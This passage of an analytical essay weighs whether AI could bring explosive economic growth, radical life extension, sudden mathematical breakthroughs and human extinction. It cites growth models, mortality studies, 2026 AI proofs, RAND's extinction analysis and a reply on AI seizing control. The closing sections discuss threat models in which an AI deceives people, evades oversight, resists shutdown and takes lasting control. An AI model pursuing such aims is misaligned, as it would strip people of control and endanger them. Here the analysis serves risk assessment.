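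### How machines could restart the acceleration

In the old feedback loop, more output led to more people, more people to more ideas, and more ideas to more output. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and population. If machines could do everything workers do, extra output could again expand the workforce, and factories can make machines much faster than parents can raise children.

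Roodman gives a simple example of how strong the restored loop could be. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds 4 units to each input in the next generation, raising each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. The growth rate keeps increasing because an idea, unlike a machine, can serve the whole economy at once. As with Jones's research equation, growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

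Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that standard growth models typically lead to explosive growth once equipment can substitute very effectively for labour. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more guarded in their 2023 review of the arguments. They thought explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour across the economy, but considered high confidence in it unwarranted. They judged most objections unlikely to be decisive, but left some questions open, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

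The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts are very sensitive to one parameter. Once AI replaces all labour, output depends only on K, the inputs that people can accumulate, raised to some power α. If α is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time, and if it is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth. This is correct about the distant future, but the slowdown can take a long time, and growth can be enormous without a singularity, as in the models of AI research. For example, if K grows by 30 per cent a year at first and α is 0.95, K is still growing by about 24 per cent a year after it has increased a hundredfold, which takes about 17 years.

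### Tasks that resist automation

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a stronger case against explosive growth. They start from William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that as some goods become cheap, spending shifts towards those that remain expensive. Farming and manufacturing now account for a small share of jobs in rich countries, partly because they have become much more productive. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

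An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. People always buy two services in equal amounts, and each service at first employs half of the workforce. AI makes the first 30 per cent more productive every year but barely affects the second, which improves by 1 per cent a year. Output grows by almost 14 per cent in the first year, as workers move to the second service. It grows by 2.7 per cent in the eleventh year and by 1.1 per cent in the twenty-first, when nearly everyone works in the second service.

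The example assumes that people cannot replace the slow service with more of the fast one, and that AI never learns to perform the slow service. If either assumption fails, the slow service no longer holds back growth. Defenders of explosive growth usually envision AI that can do every task, using robots for the physical ones, and the argument is much weaker against that scenario. It applies most to the years before full automation, and to work where customers want a human being.

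In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for signs that an economic singularity was approaching. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs, their falling prices should lead businesses to spend a growing share of their money on them. Capital's share of income should also rise, and productivity should grow faster. Most of these signs were missing. Capital's share had been rising, but too slowly to bring a singularity within the next few decades, and Nordhaus concluded that one was not near.

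His data predate the current generation of AI systems, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with data to 2026. American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, well within the range of the past seventy years, while explosive growth means 30 per cent. A break that began inside a few AI companies would show up late in national accounts, so these figures are better evidence about the economy up to now than about AI research.

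### What two or three breaks can support

Farming and industry are the only accelerations that the data show at all clearly. A third, such as the arrival of language or toolmaking, falls in a period for which the figures are mostly conjecture. Two breaks give only one interval, which is no basis for estimating when the next will come. Hanson's alternative methods produce dates for the next break ranging from 1963 to 2162. When he refitted his preferred model to data ending in 1900, the estimated doubling time of industry hardly changed, but the estimated date at which industry took over moved by forty years.

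The record undermines the common argument that growth will stay near its present rate because it has done so for two centuries. American output per person has risen steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. But a forecaster in 1700 could have made the same argument from a much longer run of slow growth. Roodman's model, using only data up to that year, would have put the chance of an economy as large as that of 1820 at about 5 per cent. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that because growth has sped up greatly before, and economists do not fully understand why, we should give some probability to it speeding up again. How much depends on what AI can do, which we cannot learn from past growth figures.

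Instability can also lead to decline. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of his model in which all inputs affect one another, the boom used them up and output collapsed. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, and it assumes that people don't change their behaviour as resources run out. Flinders Island is a real but very small example of decline. Its people survived for about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, and Kremer suggests that such a small population may have lost technology faster than it could replace it.

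## Evidence on the limits of human lifespan and knowledge

A technological singularity would remove limits that people now take for granted, such as how long they live and how quickly they can discover things. National accounts would show this late, but death records, medical trials and recent mathematics give more direct evidence about both limits.

### A century of progress in a decade

Kurzweil expects lifespans to grow faster than people age. A 60-year-old who could expect to live another 25 years would find at 61 that the figure had risen to 26. He reasons that biology is becoming an information technology and will therefore improve exponentially, as computers have. Past progress was much slower. Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years over the twentieth century, or less than four months a year.

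Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a broader claim in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). He predicted that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". He means AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. One reason he gives is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. That suggests skill matters more than luck, so more skilful minds should discover more. But he is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that Amodei imagines cures for most cancers and nearly all infectious and inherited diseases.

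Amodei also suggests that people could live to 150. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so he considers it "on trend" for a compressed century to double it again (quoted at ai-for-less-suffering.pages.dev). This argument is weak, because much of the first doubling came from saving the young. If a third of people die in infancy and everyone else dies at 60, life expectancy is 40. Saving all the infants raises it to 60 without any adult living longer, and that gain can't be repeated. An average of 150 would be 28 years more than the longest life on record.

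In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, it could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technology and then grow by another factor of a million within a decade. They think the resulting century of progress could include medical advances that drastically lengthen healthy life.

A tenfold speed-up would not necessarily stop ageing, though. If a hundred years of research at the ordinary pace would fail, so would ten years at ten times that pace. The forecasts of longer life therefore depend on how treatable ageing is, as well as on how fast researchers work.

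### Slowing gains in the longest-lived countries

The main evidence against radical life extension comes from Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They analysed national death records from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Italy and France). Their main measure was life expectancy at birth, the average age a newborn would reach if death rates stayed the same as in the year of birth.

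Gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990, as Olshansky predicted that year, according to TIME (2024). Deaths have also become concentrated in a narrower range of ages. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) notes that the average lifespan has risen but the maximum has not. The study estimated that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, sportärztezeitung reports. It concluded that radical life extension this century is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

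Part of the slowdown comes from how the risk of dying rises with age. An adult's yearly risk doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age adds only about eight years of life. Raising lifespan from 85 to 150 this way would take about eight halvings, which would cut death rates to less than half a per cent of their present level. Curing any single disease falls far short of that, because an old person who escapes one disease soon dies of another. Slowing the doubling would extend life much more. If the risk doubled every 16 years from the age of 30, someone who would have died at 85 would live to about 124.

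Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* replies that past medicine treated the diseases of old age but not their cause. Researchers are now trying to treat ageing as a medical condition, so the old trend may be a poor guide to what they will achieve. It is true that no trend in death rates can rule out a new kind of treatment, but the study makes an exception for that case. The two sides disagree about how likely such a treatment is, and Fight Aging! concedes that the new therapies are not yet in wide use.

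### Why trials of ageing take years

No trial appears to have shown yet that a treatment slows overall ageing in people. The best-known proposed trial, TAME, would give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either a placebo or metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, and follow them for about six years. It would count new cases of age-related disease as well as deaths.

A hypothetical example shows why a trial that measured only deaths would take too long. Suppose 100,000 people aged 70 join a trial, and half of them take a drug that slows ageing by a fifth. Everyone starts with a 2 per cent annual risk of dying, which doubles every ten years for those on the drug and every eight years for the rest.

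| Years of follow-up | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug | Difference | Typical difference from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,034 | 1,025 | 9 | 45 |
| 3 | 3,311 | 3,226 | 85 | 78 |
| 5 | 5,882 | 5,633 | 249 | 101 |
| 10 | 13,626 | 12,532 | 1,094 | 139 |

Researchers usually want a difference between the groups about twice as large as chance would typically produce. This trial reaches that only between the third and fifth years, and with 3,000 people it would not reach it even in ten. The drug changes how fast risk builds up, so the two groups are almost identical at first, and a superintelligent statistician would have the same death counts to work with.

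More intelligence could still save a lot of time elsewhere, by choosing better drugs to test or running many trials at once. It might also lead to a substitute measure, such as a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that predicts how long someone will live. But before relying on the substitute, researchers would need at least one long trial to show that drugs which improve it also prevent deaths.

Slow trials would hold back a powerful treatment much less. A therapy that immediately gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds would halve their risk of dying, and a trial of even 3,000 people would probably show the difference within a year or so. Harm that takes a decade to develop would still take a decade to detect. Amodei's five to ten years are therefore long enough for a dramatic success, but they allow only one or two rounds of trials for a treatment with a modest effect.

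### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

If greater intelligence can speed up discovery in any field, it should do so first in mathematics. Mathematicians are limited mainly by the difficulty of the thinking, not by having to wait for patients to age. A computer can also check a proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Noqta (2026) reports that three more Erdős problems were among the ten, and that the model produced the core arguments while people prepared the manuscripts. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

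On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to write and verify a formal version.

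The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the company claimed at least some success on about 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

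Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also repaired 14 manuscripts. The withdrawn and repaired papers make up about 2 per cent of the release, but this is a minimum error rate because nobody had read most of the papers closely by then. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about half the results were released without full verification.

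In late November, still only about 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156 of the 372, had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. There appears to be no published count of the results that outside mathematicians have checked. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to list the problems the model failed to solve, because without that list nobody can tell which problems are hard for it.

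### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking result came from a person working with AI. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. One of OpenAI's October papers excluded zeros from only a quarter of the strip around that line, but this was already far more than anyone had managed before.

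Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Ignoring small factors, the October result allows the number of primes below 10¹⁶ to differ from the standard prediction by up to about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis reduces this to about 10⁸. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

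He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed it within about a day. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. Two of these programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, relative to the usual foundations of mathematics.

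A formal proof is less informative when people skip some of these steps. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for Navier-Stokes and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the model may have found two proofs, but the code does not verify the argument that people read in the paper.

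Even a correct proof may establish less than its publicity suggests. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind three of the four known fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the formal proof on 10 November. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Millennium Prize rules specifically exclude this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. The other half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, remains open.

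### Correct proofs that nobody understands

The physicists who accepted the Yang-Mills proof said they did not claim to fully understand the written version, which runs to 1,147 pages. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that one of OpenAI's October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had simplified his own work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to the interview as relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Alpöge says he published his argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

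This resembles the sign of a singularity closest to Vinge's meaning, which is results that work but that no expert can explain even after years of study. The resemblance is slight so far, because mathematicians have had only weeks to study these proofs. Unexplained proofs also predate AI. Humans needed tens of thousands of pages to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human had fully understood the proof.

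AI may also make human mathematics more reliable. In November the start-up Axiom Math said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising that classification. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. Formalisation shows mathematicians which arguments are worth trying to understand, although it does not explain them.

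Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. The AI's proof of half of the Yang-Mills problem built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished that half by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof needed more skilled labour, which AI can supply in quantity, but no leap beyond human understanding. He guesses that the other half is "pretty far off" because no comparable groundwork exists.

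### Limits that intelligence can and cannot lift

Some obstacles to knowledge exist only because skilled thought is scarce, and AI removed several of them in 2026. Others would remain for any mind, however intelligent, even a machine not bound by Ord's ceilings on intelligence.

Some experiments take a long time, such as trials of ageing drugs. A reply to a signal sent to a star 100 light years away would take at least 200 years to reach us. Better theory can reduce the number of experiments people need, but only where the theory is good enough to replace them.

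**Chaotic systems.** Tiny errors in today's weather measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If these errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would extend it by only about 40. A superhuman forecaster could use the data better but could not recover details that nobody had measured. People can still forecast averages despite chaos, such as July being warmer than January in London.

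Nothing carries information faster than light, and erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Present computers produce far more heat than this minimum, so these limits allow for much more efficient machines. They rule out unlimited computing on a finite supply of energy, at least with ordinary methods of computing, but they do not prevent machines from outperforming people.

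In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication, whether it has a whole-number solution. One such equation is y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. One of OpenAI's October papers claims that this is also impossible for solutions in fractions, though Leech and colleagues note that this result depends on two other unconfirmed results from the release. A better machine could settle many more individual equations, but no machine could have a method that works for all of them.

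AI has also helped to locate such limits. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI claimed in November to have found the lowest possible growth rate for the work of multiplying large square tables of numbers, a calculation central to AI. With the new method, doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that no method in the standard arithmetic model can have a lower growth rate. If the proof is correct, even greater intelligence could not lower the rate within that model. The main claims have formal proofs, but the savings on real computers depend on how efficiently engineers can implement the method.

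### Whether any of this is a break

The assumption that the hardest problems in mathematics would resist AI for a long time has clearly failed. The less familiar Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had long believed, may have failed too. It proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, and OpenAI claims to have disproved it. Human lifespan has not changed comparably. The longest life on record ended in 1997, and no treatment tested since then has made a longer one likely.

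In mathematics, 2026 comes close to a break with the past. In January, mathematicians had little reason from experience to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the year. Yet they can still say what the new results mean, check many of them and make fallible forecasts, as Witten has done. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, is handling an awkward case under its old rules, which require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that in early December the institute had not decided who, if anyone, should get the money.

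Outside mathematics, little has changed so far. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, and much research already assumed it was true. Physicists likewise relied on Yang-Mills theory long before anyone proved that it exists. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results. He expects some to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas, or once people let AI apply them.

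Cryptography could be an exception to this slow path, because it protects data with calculations that are too hard to carry out. AIAIAI.FYI lists a December report in which Anthropic says Claude found a new approach to the problems behind codes designed to resist quantum computers. A method that broke widely used codes would matter immediately, without any factory or clinical trial, but the report does not establish that Claude has found one.

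## Base rates and scenario studies of human extinction

Researchers can study past accelerations in growth, but they cannot estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. They have to rely on indirect evidence: how long humans have survived, what happened to other species, what followed earlier inventions, and whether a particular cause could kill everyone.

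### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, and μ stands for that risk, the probability of surviving for t years is

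P = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, μt would be 200,000 ÷ 87,000, or about 2.3, and P would be about 10 per cent. Surviving this long would have taken some luck, but not an extraordinary amount. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, μt would be about 14.3 and P a little under one in a million, so a risk that high is very hard to reconcile with humanity's survival so far.

An earlier starting date gives a tighter limit:

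| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a 10% chance | Yearly risk that makes survival a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

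These figures are upper bounds. The true natural risk may be far below all of them, since a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would make our survival even more likely. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 over a century.

The limit covers unknown natural causes of extinction as well as known ones, because either would have ended the record. It also holds if the risk varied over time, because the probability of surviving the whole period depends only on the average risk.

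Other records fit these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres also fit, even though by one estimate they occur about every 17,000 years. If each were likely to kill everyone, people would probably not have lasted, and communities in South Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which occurred 74,000 years ago.

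### Only survivors can do the sum

If people needed 200,000 years to develop science, then anyone able to do this calculation would find that humanity had survived at least that long, however dangerous the world had been. They couldn't tell from that record alone whether humanity had been safe or lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that species that survived by luck would usually have a short history. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and science typically took a million years to appear. Nearly every species would die out first. The few that developed science would do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, much less than the 200,000 years humans have survived.

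They modelled this by treating the ability to study one's own past as a single step that happens by chance. However slow they made the step, the 10 per cent limit rose only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Two other models, one in which the chance of the step increases over time and one in which several steps must follow one another, give similar results unless the settings make an early arrival almost impossible.

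The objection succeeds completely in their remaining model, where science takes a fixed time and can never come early, so a survival record of that length gives no information about the risk. They find this implausible, because at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 only about one species in 485 million would survive 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck has to explain why similar luck could never have produced science early.

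To show that timing can vary, they point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is modest support, because dating fossils takes far more knowledge than making art. Comparisons with other species are better evidence, because the survival of an ordinary mammal species had little effect on whether people would exist to study it.

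### Dangers our ancestors did not face

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and with t = 81 the same formula gives a 10 per cent limit of about 1 in 35 a year, which rules out very little. Machines that outdo people at everything do not exist yet, so t = 0 and the formula gives no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that man-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his odds imply an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their highest upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, however, and a later RAND study gives reason to think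 it is too high.

Modern life can also make natural hazards worse, for instance when aircraft spread a disease that would once have died out locally. Given the limits on natural risk, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14 for a natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000.

### Comparing AI with other threats, species and inventions

Where no record exists, forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past events that the new one resembles. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. Depending on how he chose and combined the classes, the starting probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 came out anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These are his main classes, with the probabilities they suggest over fifty years:

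| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Species after a more capable one appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |

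The choice of reference class affects the estimate most. Someone who thinks of AGI as one more proposed threat, like an asteroid, will start with a probability of extinction more than a thousand times lower than someone who thinks of it as a new and cleverer species.

The same fact can support very different estimates. About half the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after people reached them. Freitas-Groff notes that people are one of eight species of great ape and that the others have not, to his knowledge, driven any species to extinction. Dividing 50 per cent by eight gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives about 0.1 per cent. If intelligence matters only once it reaches the human level, neither division makes sense and the figure stays at 50 per cent. But large animals were unusually vulnerable, and projections from the current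 status of all mammals suggest that 16 per cent of species will die out within a century.

The averaging method matters almost as much. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average is about 4 per cent, but the geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence, is about 0.03 per cent. For example, the ordinary average of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent, while their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent.

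The figures for inventions come mostly from an assumption. No invention has caused human extinction, so a plain count would give a probability of zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard statistical rule that, in effect, adds one imaginary case and counts it as half an extinction. After seven inventions without an extinction, the rule gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6 per cent, for the next, and after 80 it gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6 per cent. The answer depends on how many past inventions someone considers threatening, and on whether gunpowder and dynamite count as one or two.

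Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments. Still, it shows that concern about AI and extinction needn't rest on speculation alone. Most of the comparisons don't support a probability above one half, so an estimate that high needs support from the remaining comparisons or from other arguments.

He also estimated that AGI might come to control 5 to 60 per cent of humanity's resources. In his comparisons, control is much more common than extinction. For example, people decide what happens to gorillas, but gorillas still exist. If AI followed the same pattern, humans would be more likely to survive but permanently lose control than to go extinct.

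### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon looked for a specific sequence of events through which AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society that left survivors. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help policymakers.

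RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision or if an AI gained unauthorized access. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Governments could weaken the safeguards within a few years, but the finding about survivors should hold for longer because it depends on the size of the arsenals and on the climate.

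In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health was more pessimistic about nuclear war. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that the Commission put nuclear war and the resulting famine in its top category, threats that could lead to extinction by 2100, along with malicious uses of AI such as developing bioweapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both remains low. The Commission sorted hundreds of threats by potential harm, whereas RAND tried to work out whether one war would leave any survivors. RAND's analysis is therefore the better guide to whether anyone would survive, although Vermeer's "most likely" leaves room for doubt.

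The RAND team could not reach a firm verdict on engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still thought an attack that killed nearly everyone was probably possible. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening, because the attacker would have to reach them by some other means. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, adds that for humanity to go extinct, people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. One randomised trial has tested how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work.

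Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable even if AI sped it up, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the same passage says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, since a human group with the same factories and secrecy would pose the same danger.

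In all these scenarios, the researchers concluded, an AI would fail unless it had four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last is easy to overlook. If most people died, the power stations and data centres that the AI depended on would almost certainly stop, and it would still have to deal with the survivors. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing a loss of control, because they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

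Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, arguing that a halt makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. But someone could value the benefits highly and still accept a delay to obtain them more safely.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, replied the following month that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would not have to wait for capable robots, since it could hire people or trick them into doing the work.

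This is a good answer to the obstacle that RAND found hardest to overcome. A ruler with centuries to act and no opponents could find the isolated communities one by one. It could also leave people alive until machines were able to run the power stations, avoiding the collapse that RAND expects to stop the AI. Dutch history also supports the argument, because control of the country made it possible for the Nazis to murder about three-quarters of its Jews during the occupation.

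But the Germans already had an army inside the Netherlands when it surrendered. An AI would first have to acquire comparable power over the whole world, and the Observatory's example doesn't show how it would. Most of the Dutch survived, and foreign armies ended the occupation after five years. An AI with worldwide control would face no outside armies, but its rule could still end if people found a weakness or rival systems fought it. If the chance of that were 1 per cent a year, the AI would have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for a century and less than one chance in 20,000 of keeping it for a thousand years. To keep control indefinitely, it would need a yearly risk very close to zero.

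A secure AI would also need some reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it. The RAND researchers hold that none of their three scenarios could lead to extinction unless someone intended it. This is convincing for those scenarios, because each needs sustained effort against people trying to survive, but it is less convincing as a general rule. People hunted the megafauna for food, and species disappeared without anyone intending it. Similarly, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, people die because the machine uses what they need to live. An AI that was indifferent to people and had lasting control might therefore meet RAND's other three conditions and cause extinction without intending to.

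RAND makes a strong case that an AI could not easily kill everyone while people still held power and could resist. The Observatory is right that that difficulty offers little protection after a permanent loss of control. Neither estimated how likely such a loss is.

### Means that nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that a future AI would have no reason to restrict itself to RAND's three methods. The total risk of extinction from AI has two parts:

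total risk = risk from known means + risk from unknown means alone

Studying nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering can reduce uncertainty about the risk of extinction from known means, but it provides no figure for the risk from other means. If experts agreed that known means contributed 0.1 per cent, the total risk could still be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

A study of known means of extinction can miss those not yet known. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that, a century ago, extinction from nuclear weapons may have seemed extremely implausible. A study in 1900 could have assessed plagues and famines correctly and still omitted nuclear weapons. For natural risks, humanity's survival record fills this gap, but AI has no comparable record.

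None of this makes the risk from unknown means large. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, has said it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios for how AI would end humanity. One would expect that difficulty whether the danger came from methods beyond present knowledge or no such methods existed. In the Los Angeles Times, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, dismisses the arguments as science fiction. He may be right about particular scenarios, but showing that a scenario is far-fetched doesn't set a limit on what a more capable machine could invent.

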